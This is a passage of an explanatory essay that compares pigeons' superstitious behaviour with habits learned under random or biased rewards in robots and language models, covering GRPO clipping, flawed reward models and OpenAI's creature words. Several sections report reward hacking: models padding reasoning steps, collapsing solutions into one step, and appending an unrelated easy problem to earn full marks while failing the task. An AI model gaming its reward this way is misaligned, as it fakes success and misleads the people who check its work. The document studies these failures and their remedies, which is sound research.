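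The terminal response was nearly always pecking at the wall that held the food opening. One bird put its head in the opening instead on the variable schedule, but it too began pecking after it moved to the fixed schedule. Once a bird had started pecking, it never changed to another terminal response, though the free food continued for another 45 to 140 sessions. The birds that had to peck for their food behaved much the same way, so the requirement seemed to affect mainly where they pecked.

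Chance alone would rarely produce this agreement. If each of four birds were equally likely to pick up any of five movements by accident, the probability of all four ending up with the same one would be (1/5)³, or 0.008. A defender of the chance account can answer that the movements were not equally likely. If hungry pigeons peck more than they do anything else, food will usually arrive while they are pecking.

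The early sessions are evidence against that answer. At first, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening, and this was also the behaviour that food most often followed. Skinner's loop should have made it the habit, but the birds abruptly stopped doing it and began pecking instead. One bird, which had not pecked in any of its first seven sessions, switched to pecking in its eighth.

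Staddon and Simmelhag compared the chance account to breeding mice that were already white for 20 generations, without selecting for colour, and then crediting their whiteness to "accidental selection". Food that comes regardless of behaviour doesn't select for any behaviour either, so what the pigeons do must mostly reflect tendencies they already had. Staddon and Simmelhag accepted that a few coincidences might mislead a bird for a while, but found this unconvincing as an explanation of a lasting habit.

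Their own explanation for most of the pecking was that food makes pigeons peck. When meals come regularly, the time since the last one becomes a signal for the next, and the bird starts to peck in advance, as Pavlov's dogs salivated before they were fed. They conceded that this did not explain every case. The explanation also fits the phrase "already had" only loosely, because although pigeons do peck for food, these birds had not been pecking the wall before the feedings began.

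### Where the food comes from

Timberlake and Lucas, in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (1985), reported nine further experiments, most of them with food every 15 seconds in a larger cage. Their birds also behaved alike, but hardly any pecked. Nearly all stayed by the wall with the food hopper, where they stepped from side to side, bumped the wall with their breasts, scratched at it and bobbed or swung their heads. One of four birds of another breed pecked, as did two of four birds trained for 50 days instead of the usual 20.

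Several of the experiments tested the chance account. In one, Timberlake and Lucas first trained two pigeons to turn in circles and two to peck the wall, so that free food would often arrive during those movements. The observer did not know which bird had learned which movement. Both movements soon declined, and all four birds took up the usual behaviour by the wall. In another experiment, they stopped the food for 12 sessions, until the birds stood nearly motionless. When the food resumed, the birds went back to what they had done before. After a similar break, Skinner's hopping pigeon had begun walking about instead, which had looked like good evidence for chance.

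Rewarding the behaviour made surprisingly little difference. When staying near the hopper brought food sooner, the birds still walked away after eating, and three of the four spent a slightly smaller share of their time at the wall. When approaching the wall cancelled the food, all four birds developed the behaviour anyway. One kept it up, while the others gradually replaced it with circling or standing to one side, which pigeons in the earlier experiments had also done.

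Timberlake and Lucas concluded that regularly delivered food brings out parts of pigeons' normal food-finding behaviour, and that the surroundings affect which parts appear. When they moved the hopper to the middle of the floor, two of four birds walked in circles around it with their heads down, much as pigeons search the ground for grain. The other two still spent some time at the walls. The bumping and bobbing were harder to explain. Timberlake and Lucas noted that they resembled young pigeons' begging for food, but did not claim to have explained them.

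Defenders of Skinner's account can reply that accidental reinforcement has to start from some existing behaviour, and nobody disputes that pigeons bring tendencies into the cage. If the birds bob at the wall just before most meals, each meal may strengthen the bobbing, whatever started it. Herrnstein and Morse's pigeon, which kept pecking for weeks after its food stopped depending on pecks, fits this account well.

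Timberlake and Lucas replied that if coincidences with reward had shaped the behaviour, the birds should have started out alike and diverged as each met different coincidences. They had the impression that behaviour varied more at the start than at the end, though they admitted that they could not measure this precisely or rule out some role for accident in maintaining the behaviour. They suggested that the pecking persisted because training had made pecking at a lit key part of the bird's natural way of getting food. This is possible, but it shows a weakness in their account. Without an independent list of a species' natural movements, researchers can count almost any persistent habit as natural after the fact.

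### Habits that cost food

A stronger argument against accidental reinforcement comes from animals that keep up a behaviour even though it delays or prevents the reward. Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for commercial displays, described such cases in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961). They taught a raccoon to drop a coin into a metal box for food. The raccoon was slow to let go of the coin and rubbed it against the inside of the box. When it had to deposit two coins, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse over time, even though it brought no reward and delayed the food. Raccoons handle some of their natural food similarly.

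Pigeons will also peck a key when they do not need to peck to get food. Brown and Jenkins (1968), whose experiment Staddon and Simmelhag summarise, lit a key for a few seconds before each delivery of food. In most cases, fewer than a hundred pairings of light and food were enough to make the pigeons peck the key. Psychologists call this autoshaping, because the birds acquire the response without a trainer.

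Williams and Williams (1969) then made each peck turn off the light and cancel the food. The pigeons kept pecking. If a peck always cancels food that would otherwise have come, the contingency is as bad as it can be:

ΔP = P(food | peck) − P(food | no peck) = 0 − 1 = −1

This pecking is not superstitious in either the strict or the wide sense, because it affects the outcome. It matters because the food never came straight after a peck, so chance pairings of the two could hardly have kept the pecking going.

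The raccoon's coin is the closest thing in these experiments to a learned reward. The raccoon learned to value coins because they led to food, and the robot's engineers value a progress score because high scores usually go with delivered boxes. In both cases the signal stands in for the outcome and arrives before it. The raccoon then spent its time on the coin instead of getting food.

The comparison is limited because the raccoon could see and handle the coin, whereas reward usually affects a policy only as a number in the update. The coin's acquired value might explain why the raccoon was reluctant to let go, but not the rubbing, which was a habit the raccoon already had. Similarly, a robot's turn could come from both a starting policy that supplies the movement and a scorer that gives it a slightly higher reward.

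### Language models rewarded by coin flips

Rewarding a language model's answers by coin flip is equivalent to giving an animal food on a timer. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, in *Spurious Rewards*. Each answer got a single random number when it was complete, so the reward was neither learned nor dense.

The training used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), in which the model writes several answers to each question and each answer's reward is compared with the group's average. If four answers earn 1, 0, 1 and 0, the method subtracts the average of 0.5 and divides by the standard deviation, also 0.5, to get 1, −1, 1 and −1. These numbers serve as Ψ in the update, and every token in an answer gets the same one. When rewards are assigned by coin flip, the numbers contain no information about which answers are right.

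Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics questions. Training with rewards assigned by coin flip raised this by 21.4 percentage points, almost three-quarters of the 29.1-point gain from rewarding correct answers. Accuracy also rose, sometimes after a slower start, when each answer had a probability of 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 of earning the reward.

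Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to a habit the model had before this training. In 65.0% of its answers, it wrote Python code and predicted the output, though it could not run the code. During training on coin flips, this share rose as high as 95.6%. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time. The paper gives two figures for answers without code, 28.0% and 35.0%.

Writing code helped this model, so the habit was not superstitious, but it grew even though the reward did not depend on whether the model wrote code. The same process could presumably strengthen a useless or harmful habit. Shao and colleagues found a possible example of a harmful one in OLMo2-7B-SFT, a model from another family. It wrote code in 98.0% of its answers, and 21.0% of those were correct, compared with 40.0% of the rest.

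Several Llama and OLMo models had no such habit to bring out. They wrote no code before training, and random rewards generally left their accuracy flat or lowered it. Simply making a model begin its answer with a sentence about using Python raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 15.0 points and lowered that of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6.

### How clipping could favour old habits

Random rewards strengthen and weaken a habit equally on average, as in the robot example with two actions. Shao and colleagues therefore needed a source of bias other than the rewards, and they proposed clipping, a feature of GRPO that keeps a policy from changing too much at once.

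GRPO can make several updates from one batch of answers. At each update it compares a token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the answer:

ratio = current probability / original probability

With a typical clipping range of 0.2, a rewarded answer stops raising a token's probability once that probability exceeds 1.2 times its original value. A penalised answer stops lowering it once it falls below 0.8 times the original. Updates that move the probability back towards its original value still apply.

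Suppose a token that begins a block of code has an original probability of 0.9. Its upper limit would be 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never blocks an increase. Its lower limit is 0.72. If penalties push the probability below that, further penalties from the same batch have no effect, while rewards still raise it. On average, clipping therefore raises this token's probability.

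A token with an original probability of 0.05 has clipping limits of 0.04 and 0.06, and its probability can cross either one. Once rewards have raised the probability by about 0.01, clipping blocks them from raising it further, but penalties still push it down. Over many batches, this favours whatever the model already tends to write.

Clipping has no effect on the first update from a batch, when every ratio is 1. Shao and colleagues used this to test their explanation, removing clipping in three ways, two of which left only one update per batch. In the runs with clipping, accuracy and the use of code both rose. The runs without it produced no reliable gain over 650 training steps, though some runs with other random seeds did improve. In 2025 they left the exact mechanism to future work, but in the 2026 revision they name clipping as the explanation.

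### The case against clipping

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same model with similar settings and reached a different conclusion. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Training often improved accuracy without clipping and could lower it with clipping. They also calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

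Even at that ratio, a small correction could matter if it always pointed the same way, because the ordinary part is random and its pushes largely cancel. Over 300 updates, random pushes of size 17 would typically add up to about 17 × √300, or 294, while steady pushes of size 1 would add up to 300. The repeated runs are better evidence than the ratio. The model sometimes improved in Shao's own unclipped runs, so clipping is not necessary for the improvement, though it may still make the result more consistent.

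Chen and colleagues found that clipping made the policy more concentrated on a few kinds of answer, roughly as one would expect if training favours habits the policy already had. But this did not guarantee better performance. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

Their own explanation is that stronger models have fewer wrong answers for a coin flip to reward. In a group of G answers with c correct ones, they calculate the expected loss from random rewards as

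c(G − c) / G

With 16 answers, the loss, c(G − c)/G, is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The smaller loss may explain why strong models train more steadily. It does not explain why they improve, because the loss equals the total push that accurate rewards would have given to the correct answers, and random rewards provide none of that push on average.

Others suspect that reward brings out memorised answers. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, when shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined a Qwen model during training that rewarded wrong answers. The model assigned increasing probability to memorised MATH-500 answers but decreasing probability to the full text, which did not happen with newer problems or with Llama.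 Shao's results also point to memorisation. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

A memorised answer is also something the learner already had, so the dispute is more about what the training brought out, and how, than about whether the model learned any mathematics from the coin flips. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

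### Same answers, same rewards, different models

If the starting model matters, two models should respond differently to the same training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two saved versions of OLMo-2-1124-7B. The earlier version was from the end of the model's general training on 3,896 billion tokens, mostly from the web. The later one had trained on 5 billion more tokens, from a selection with more high-quality and task-focused text.

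Mao and colleagues had each version write a set of answers, assigned coin-flip rewards to them, and trained both versions on both sets, so that each comparison used identical answers and rewards. They ran each combination 16 times, with 500 updates per run. They then tested the models on newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the results.

| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Accuracy before | Mean gain | Accuracy of best run |
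|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | +4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | +2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | +13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from both sets, and the answers and rewards cannot explain the difference. This is also evidence that Chen's explanation is incomplete, because both versions had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance.

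The best runs, however, overstate the typical gain. In the second row, one run rose by 66.5 points, from 13.5% to 80.0%. The mean gain over all 16 runs was 4.5 points, or 72 points in total, so the other 15 runs gained an average of about 0.4 points. In the last row, the same calculation gives the other runs an average gain of nearly 12 points, so the effect there was broader. Chance apparently still has a large effect on the results, even when the starting model determines what training can bring out.

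The effect also appeared and disappeared as the model developed. In a separate experiment with 12 versions from this later stage of training, each writing its own answers, the mean gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three versions.

The prompt also mattered. Mao and colleagues took a somewhat later version, which started at 20.5% accuracy, and replaced the training questions with random tokens. In 32 runs they kept an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning, and in another 32 the whole prompt was random. The best run with the instruction reached 68.5%, while every run without it stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

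Neither condition included a problem to solve, so the instruction probably worked by getting the model to write the way it does when solving mathematics problems. Random rewards could then strengthen some of that behaviour. Similarly, moving the pigeons' hopper from the wall to the floor influenced which existing behaviour appeared. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) makes the related proposal that random rewards can help when the prompts are narrow, for example all mathematics, and the model already tends to answer them correctly.

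### What to look for, and what to change

If reward brought out a habit the robot already had, the engineers should find some trace of the turn before training on reward began. Robots with the same starting policy should also tend to acquire the same habit, whatever their random seeds, while robots with another starting policy may not. Comparing saved versions of the policy is one way to check.

A trace of the habit in the starting policy is stronger evidence for this view than agreement between separate runs, because a shared delay or error in the reward can also make runs agree. The agents in the game *Invest* all learned to walk to a far corner, although they had started from random networks with no habits to bring out. Failing to find a trace is less conclusive, because a policy may contain a tendency that shows only with certain prompts or in certain surroundings. Similarly, the pigeons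 did not peck the wall until regular food brought the pecking out.

The remedy is to change the starting model or the data it learned from. If the robot copied its turn from demonstrations, the engineers could record new ones without the turn, or cut it from the old ones, and then train on reward again. With a language model, they could remove stock phrases from the example answers or start from another model. A better baseline or a larger batch would help less, because they reduce noise and the tendency was there before any noise.

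Mao's comparison suggests that small changes in data can matter. The later version had trained on 5 billion more tokens, about 0.13% of what the model had already seen, yet it responded quite differently to the same rewards. However, that change made the model more responsive and did not remove a particular habit. A short round of extra training might suppress a robot's turn only until reward brings it out again. Three days of training made two of the pigeons turn in circles and the other two peck the wall, but all four went back to bumping and bobbing by the hopper once the free food began.

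## The view that the learned reward itself pays for the behaviour

If the progress score is higher for robots that turn, changing the starting policy will not get rid of the turn for long. Robots with quite different starting policies would tend to acquire the habit, because they all train on the same score. On this view the error is in the scorer and was there before the robot's first attempt. Such habits are superstitious only in the wide sense.

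### How a scorer comes to value a turn

Suppose the scorer learned from 1,000 comparisons, each between a video clip recorded by a skilled operator and one recorded by a beginner. The skilled operators swung the robot round to keep its cable from tangling, then grasped the boxes cleanly. The beginners ignored the cable and fumbled the boxes. People preferred the skilled operator's clip each time because of the grasp.

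A very simple scorer might add g points for a clean grasp and t points for a turn. In every comparison the two clips then differ by g + t points, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives

P(skilled clip preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(g + t))

The probability depends only on the sum of the points for the grasp and the turn. If the sum is 3, the probability is 0.95, whether all 3 points are for the grasp or all 3 are for the turn. The verdicts therefore don't determine how the points are divided, which depends instead on a detail of the fitting method. Designers often add a small penalty on the squares of the model's weights to discourage extreme values. The squares add up to 9 with all 3 points on one feature but only 4.5 with 1.5 points on each, so the fit gives the turn as many points as the grasp.

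Testing the scorer on new clips from the same operators would not reveal that it rewards turns, because turns and clean grasps go together in those clips too. The engineers would need to compare a clip of a clean grasp without a turn to one of a fumble after a turn. Both clips would get the same score, so the scorer would rank them no better than chance.

Real data are rarely this bad, but comparisons that separate two features become scarce as the features become more correlated. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) calculates how scarce. If both features follow bell curves with correlation ρ, the share of comparisons in which they point in opposite directions is

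1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

Out of 1,000 comparisons, this leaves 500 when the features are unrelated, 144 when their correlation is 0.9, and 45 when it is 0.99. When the correlation is high, estimates of each feature's value depend heavily on a few unusual cases. The paper's example uses two features that both matter, truthfulness and following instructions, but the arithmetic is the same when one is useless. Even if the data set includes some counterexamples, the scorer could easily learn to rate turning slightly higher.

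### What a 2% bonus does to the policy

Suppose the robot always delivers the box, and its progress scores add up to 1.00 without a turn and 1.02 with one. The bonus, δ, is 0.02. In the two-action policy from the chance account, the log-odds of turning, d, rise by 2α(r − b)(1 − p) after a turn and fall by 2α(r − b)p after an attempt without one. Weighting these changes by their probabilities gives

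average change in d = 2αp(1 − p) × [(1.02 − b) − (1.00 − b)] = 2αp(1 − p)δ

The baseline b cancels out of the average change, so no choice of baseline removes the bias. When the two rewards were equal, the average change was zero. With unequal rewards, it is small but always positive. For a step size of 0.5 and a robot that turns half the time, it is 0.005 per update. If each update equals the average change, the probability of turning rises from 50% to 90% in about 660 updates. The drift then slows because the robot rarely tries the alternative, and reaching 99% takes about 5,400 updates in total.

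A good baseline makes the drift towards turning steadier. When the robot turns half the time, its average reward is 1.01. With that as the baseline, a turn earns 0.01 more than expected and becomes more likely, while an attempt without a turn earns 0.01 less than expected and becomes less likely, so both move the policy towards turning. Without a baseline, single attempts would move d up or down by about 0.5, and near 50% the bonus's steady push of 0.005 would need something like 10,000 updates to add up to as much as the random steps. Averaging 100 attempts per update cuts this to about 100 updates. Baselines and averaging reduce chance drift, but they also let a biased reward shift the policy more steadily. Ten robots trained with this bonus would all drift towards turning, whereas chance alone would leave them with different habits.

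Some training methods also magnify a small bonus. GRPO, the method in the coin-flip experiments, does so because it divides each reward's difference from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all four attempts in a group succeed and two include a turn, the rewards are 1.02, 1.00, 1.02 and 1.00. Their average is 1.01 and their standard deviation is 0.01, so the update uses 1, −1, 1 and −1. It would use the same numbers if the two attempts without a turn had failed.

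If one of the attempts without a turn fails and earns 0, the successful attempts get about 0.59 with a turn and 0.55 without, so the turn makes little difference. A slight bias in the scorer may therefore matter most once the robot rarely fails and little else distinguishes its attempts.

### The spinning arm

Tien and colleagues did the first systematic study of this problem in 2022, using simulated tasks whose true reward they knew. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

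Tien and colleagues took an expert policy, replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones, and recorded 324 attempts. They used the true reward, not human judges, to decide which attempt was better in each of the 52,326 possible pairs. The reward model learned from these comparisons and scored every step, so the reward was both learned and dense. They then trained agents on this reward for a million steps, and trained other agents on the true reward for comparison.

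| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of agents with the learned reward | Success of agents with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In Reacher, the failing agents received an average learned reward of 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the successful ones. The failing agents had found behaviour that the reward model scored higher than the correct behaviour, so poor training does not explain the failures.

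In Reacher, that behaviour was to fold the arm and spin it very fast. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort of the movement. But the reward model's input also included the speed of the joints, and in its training data high speed was slightly correlated with high reward. It therefore learned to give slightly higher rewards for faster movement.

This preference did little harm at the speeds in the recordings. The model correctly ranked an arm that only folded up below one that reached the target. But the agent could keep increasing its speed. In an invented example, a bonus of 0.02 per unit of speed adds only 0.1 to the reward at a speed of 5, but 2 at a speed of 100. A small error that hardly affects the ranking of recorded attempts can therefore dominate the reward once the agent moves faster than anything in the recordings.

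In most recorded attempts at the Feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it backwards towards the face usually brought it closer. The reward model learned to give more reward for a lower signed distance, which becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch, partly because the reward model had given too much weight to two of the arm's joints.

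Nobody planted these coincidences, so the study is good evidence that they arise by themselves. It is weaker evidence about harmless habits, because the Reacher agent spun instead of reaching, whereas the warehouse robot turns and then delivers the box. Still, a reward model that can learn to score spinning above success can presumably also learn to add a little reward for a movement that doesn't interfere with the task. Such an error would be harder to notice, because the success rate would not fall.

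More data of the same kind raised success in Feeding from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 60.3% with the full set, but only from 4.0% to 10.0% in Reacher and from 0% to 1.3% in Itch Scratching. Errors in the verdicts made the policies worse but barely affected the reward models' accuracy. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to a worse policy than another with 98.5%.

Tien and colleagues found an exception to these failures in HalfCheetah, a simulated runner whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. That speed was one of the reward model's inputs, and with at least 7,140 comparisons the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one. Learned rewards seem to be safest when the outcome depends on one simple feature that is included in the model's input.

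### Calm water and red cubes

Later experiments deliberately built in the coincidence, which shows more clearly what the reward model has learned. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, had an agent carry a glass of water across a small grid to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms down when it stops. In recordings of agents that walk straight to the goal and stop there, calm water coincides with success. A reward model can therefore learn to reward calm water, which the agent can get by stopping anywhere.

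The reward model made this mistake in some runs but not others. On a version of the grid with lava, the standard method averaged a return of 8.70 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.83. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti attribute most of the differences between methods to how often the reward model settled on the wrong goal. Under this explanation, chance still plays a part, but in the training of the reward model rather than the agent.

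In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, one red and one blue. In the training data for picking up a cube, the larger one was always red. A reward model that worked from images agreed with 83.3% of new verdicts when the colours stayed the same, but only 16.7% when they were swapped. Guessing would have given 50%, so the model had learned to favour red. On the task of pulling a cube, the same swap reduced accuracy from 100% to 5.3%.

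A reward model that received numerical measurements of the scene instead of images did better. Its performance fell from 98.0% to 54.0% on picking up the cube, and hardly at all on pushing it. This is a concern for the warehouse robot, whose scorer uses a camera. Increasing the comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task improved the standard methods only marginally, as one would expect if none of the extra comparisons showed a large blue cube next to a small red one.

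### How the creature words spread

The best-documented case outside a laboratory is probably the rise in creature words in OpenAI's chat models, although the reward was not dense. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that it was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as everywhere else.

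The prompt for the Nerdy personality included an instruction to use playful language, which could explain some of the behaviour without any fault in the reward. But OpenAI's audit found that the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to answers with the creature words in most data sets. The audit compared answers to the same problem, so the difference cannot be due to some problems leading to both goblins and high scores. This does not quite show that the words themselves raised the score, because answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Replacing only the word and scoring the answer again would show whether the word itself made the difference.

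OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. Growth among users varied much more by personality. OpenAI's chart comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 shows goblin mentions rising by 3,881% for the Nerdy personality, 737% for "Quirky" and 265% for "Friendly", and falling for "Efficient" and "Professional". The habit apparently spread most to styles that resembled the one OpenAI had rewarded.

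The company also found a second way the habit spread. It used some of the models' own answers as examples for later training, in which a model learns to imitate text directly. Answers with goblins got high rewards and some of them became examples, so the next model was more likely to mention goblins before any reward training. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often. A habit that one model learned from a faulty reward can therefore come from imitation in the next.

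In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered those words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI resorted to instructing the model in Codex, its programming tool, not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

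### How 19 steps became 39

Dense learned rewards for reasoning have produced a different habit. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a process reward model to explain and judge each step of a mathematical solution before giving a verdict on the whole. They then used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several reward formulas. One of them combined the share of steps judged correct with the final verdict:

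reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

The verdict is 1 for a solution judged correct and 0 otherwise. During training with this formula, both the reward and the number of steps rose steadily. At training step 80, the model solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps. At training step 270, it took 39 steps to reach the same correct answer. The later solution had one step noting that a number was in base b, another noting the same of a second number, and a third noting that both needed converting. The model then converted the first number in one step and simplified the result in the next.

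The padding raises the reward by increasing the fraction of steps marked correct. Suppose the reward model marks two of the 19 steps as wrong. The first part of the reward is then 0.4 × 17/19, or 0.358. Adding 20 trivial steps, all marked correct, raises it to 0.4 × 37/39, or 0.379. The increase of about 0.02 is roughly the same as the bonus for the robot's turn. If the reward model had marked every original step as correct, the padding would not have raised the reward.

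The hand-written formula is therefore partly responsible for the behaviour, along with the learned reward model, which may have been right that every trivial step was correct. A second formula, which used the reward model's judgement of each step to decide which parts of a solution to reinforce, exposed a weakness in the reward model itself. Without a penalty on extra steps, solutions grew longer throughout training. The reward model had trouble with long solutions and marked few of their steps as wrong, so almost every step was still reinforced.

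A third formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps. With no penalty to prevent it, the model began putting its whole solution into a single step, which earned a perfect 1/1. The same starting policy and scorer produced opposite habits under different formulas. Chance would not explain why each formula had its own habit, nor would a tendency in the starting policy explain why the habits were opposite.

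### The objection that this is ordinary reward hacking

A sceptic could say that the word "superstition" is unnecessary in all of these cases, because the agents learned what the reward favoured and did more of it, which is reward hacking. Many researchers do call it that. Rahman and colleagues use the term for the growing number of steps, and *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) uses it for the general case in which a feature such as length or style raises the learned reward without affecting the true one.

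Many of these habits still come from a coincidence, but the reward model learned it instead of the agent. Skinner's pigeon received food after it hopped, and then hopped more. The warehouse scorer received favourable verdicts on clips that contained a turn, and learned to give turns more points. In both cases a learner credited something that had merely accompanied success. The robot that later trains on the score does not make this mistake, since turning really does increase its reward. The developers of *Roller Champions* wrote the bonus for skating on the wall themselves, so in that case no learner had mistaken a coincidence for a cause.

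This reply fits the spinning arm and the calm water, where the useless feature was correlated with success in the reward model's data. It may fit the goblins, though OpenAI has not published how its reward came to favour them. It fits the extra reasoning steps poorly, because splitting up a solution arithmetically raises the average, whatever the reward model's training data contained.

It does not suit another behaviour that Rahman and colleagues observed, which is reward hacking by any definition. When they did not restrict the format of the answers, the model failed to solve the problem and then appended an unrelated, easy problem with a correct solution. The reward model gave these answers full marks, while accuracy on the test problems dropped to nearly zero.

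The sceptic is also right that the agent exploits the reward model's mistake. In Reacher, the reward model learned a slight preference for speed from a coincidence, and the agent turned it into rapid spinning by pursuing the reward far beyond the recorded data. Behaviour with a superstitious origin can therefore also be reward hacking. Knowing the origin is still useful, because new data can correct a coincidence that the reward model has learned, whereas fixing a loophole in a formula requires a new formula.

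### Changing the data, the inputs or the reward

The most direct remedy is to collect comparisons that separate the turn from the clean grasp. The engineers could record clean grasps without a turn and fumbles after a turn, and ask people to compare them. The scorer that gives 1.5 points to each feature predicts that people will choose each option half the time. Since people would nearly always choose the clean grasp, refitting the scorer to these comparisons would move points from the turn to the grasp.

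Hwang and colleagues' experiment offers some support for this. It included other tasks in which the larger cube was always blue. When one reward model learned from images of all four tasks together, its accuracy on picking up the cube with swapped colours rose from 16.7% to 53.3%, which is a large improvement but still only about chance level.

Adding a short reason to each verdict, such as "the cube is larger", raised accuracy further, to 96.0%. The method converts the reason into a direction in the model's internal representation and trains the model to base its preference on differences along that direction. In another version, with numerical measurements and only two tasks, giving reasons for a quarter of the comparisons was enough to reach 78.3%, compared with 54.0% for the standard method. The reasons were generated automatically and were always right. People might give vague reasons,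 or might not know why they preferred a clip.

Choosing the comparisons carefully may also help. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti selected the attempts that they expected to reduce the reward model's uncertainty most, and ranked them all. This raised the average return on the grid with lava from 8.70 to 17.65, but they say the statistical evidence for an improvement across their tasks is not particularly strong.

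Another approach is to collect new comparisons from the agent while it trains, so that the reward model is also trained on the strange behaviour its rewards have produced. Tien and colleagues tried this for 50 rounds, adding ten attempts by the latest policy each time. The reward model's test accuracy stayed high, but the agents still performed poorly. They describe the experiment as preliminary, and ten attempts per round may have been too few.

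A second approach is to give the reward model fewer irrelevant inputs. In Reacher, performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues removed the joint speeds and other features that had no influence on the true reward, and it got worse as they left more of these features in. This approach did not help in Feeding, where the problem came from the distance between spoon and mouth, which the reward model needed.

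Removing a relevant input can cause the same sort of error as including an irrelevant one. In a further test on Feeding, success was 97.3% when the reward model could see the food and 4.0% when it could not. Without that information, the model gave more weight to one of the joint angles and to parts of the robot's movement that had nothing to do with the true reward. Choosing what to remove is harder with camera input, since the engineers can't simply delete the turn from a video. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* proposes training the model to separate relevant from irrelevant information by itself, and basing the reward only on the relevant part.

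Finally, designers can correct the reward or limit its influence. If the warehouse engineers measure a bonus of 0.02 for turning, they can subtract it, but the measurement has to be accurate. If they subtract only 0.015, the remaining bonus of 0.005 still takes the robot from turning 50% of the time to 90% in about 2,700 updates, four times as many as with the full bonus. If they subtract too much, the robot will learn to avoid turning even where it needs to.

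A penalty for moving away from the starting policy limits the damage even if nobody has found the bias. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes how the final policy depends on the reward under such a penalty. For the robot, a bonus δ multiplies the odds of turning by at most e^(δ/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With a bonus of 0.02 and λ = 0.1, the odds can rise by a factor of 1.22, which takes the probability from 50% to 55%. With λ = 0.01, the probability can reach 88%. Setting λ to 0.1 still leaves room for useful behaviour, because the odds of an action that raises the reward by 1 could increase by a factor of about 22,000.

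Tien and colleagues had no success with a related penalty on the agent for straying from the reward model's training data. They measured the distance from those data with another trained network, and the agent appeared to exploit that network's errors as well.

Designers can use learned scores more sparingly where a program can check the final answer, as in mathematics. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) trains on the checker's verdict whenever some attempts at a problem succeed and others fail. It uses a process reward model only when every attempt fails, since the checker's verdict then doesn't show which attempt was better. This raised average accuracy by about 20% for a small model and 12% for a larger one. The method also subtracts the group's average from the learned scores. The paper proves that adding the same amount to every step's score in a group then has no effect, but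 a stock phrase that raises the score of only some attempts would still gain credit.

The arrangement also relies on the learned scores more than it might seem. Before training, the larger model failed every attempt at 41.7% of the problems in one data set and 79.2% in a harder one. Agrawal and colleagues found that the process reward model's scores agreed least with the correctness of the answers on the harder set, so the arrangement would depend on the scores most often where they are least reliable.

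## The view that the behaviour is useful or a reasonable bet

If engineers corrected the progress score and trained the warehouse robot to stop making the turn, it might drop more boxes. That would mean the turn had affected the task outcome all along, so it was never superstitious in either sense. Even if the turn does nothing, continuing to make it may have been a reasonable bet for a robot that had no way to detect this. Defenders of supposedly superstitious behaviour make both arguments, and some of their evidence comes from pigeons.

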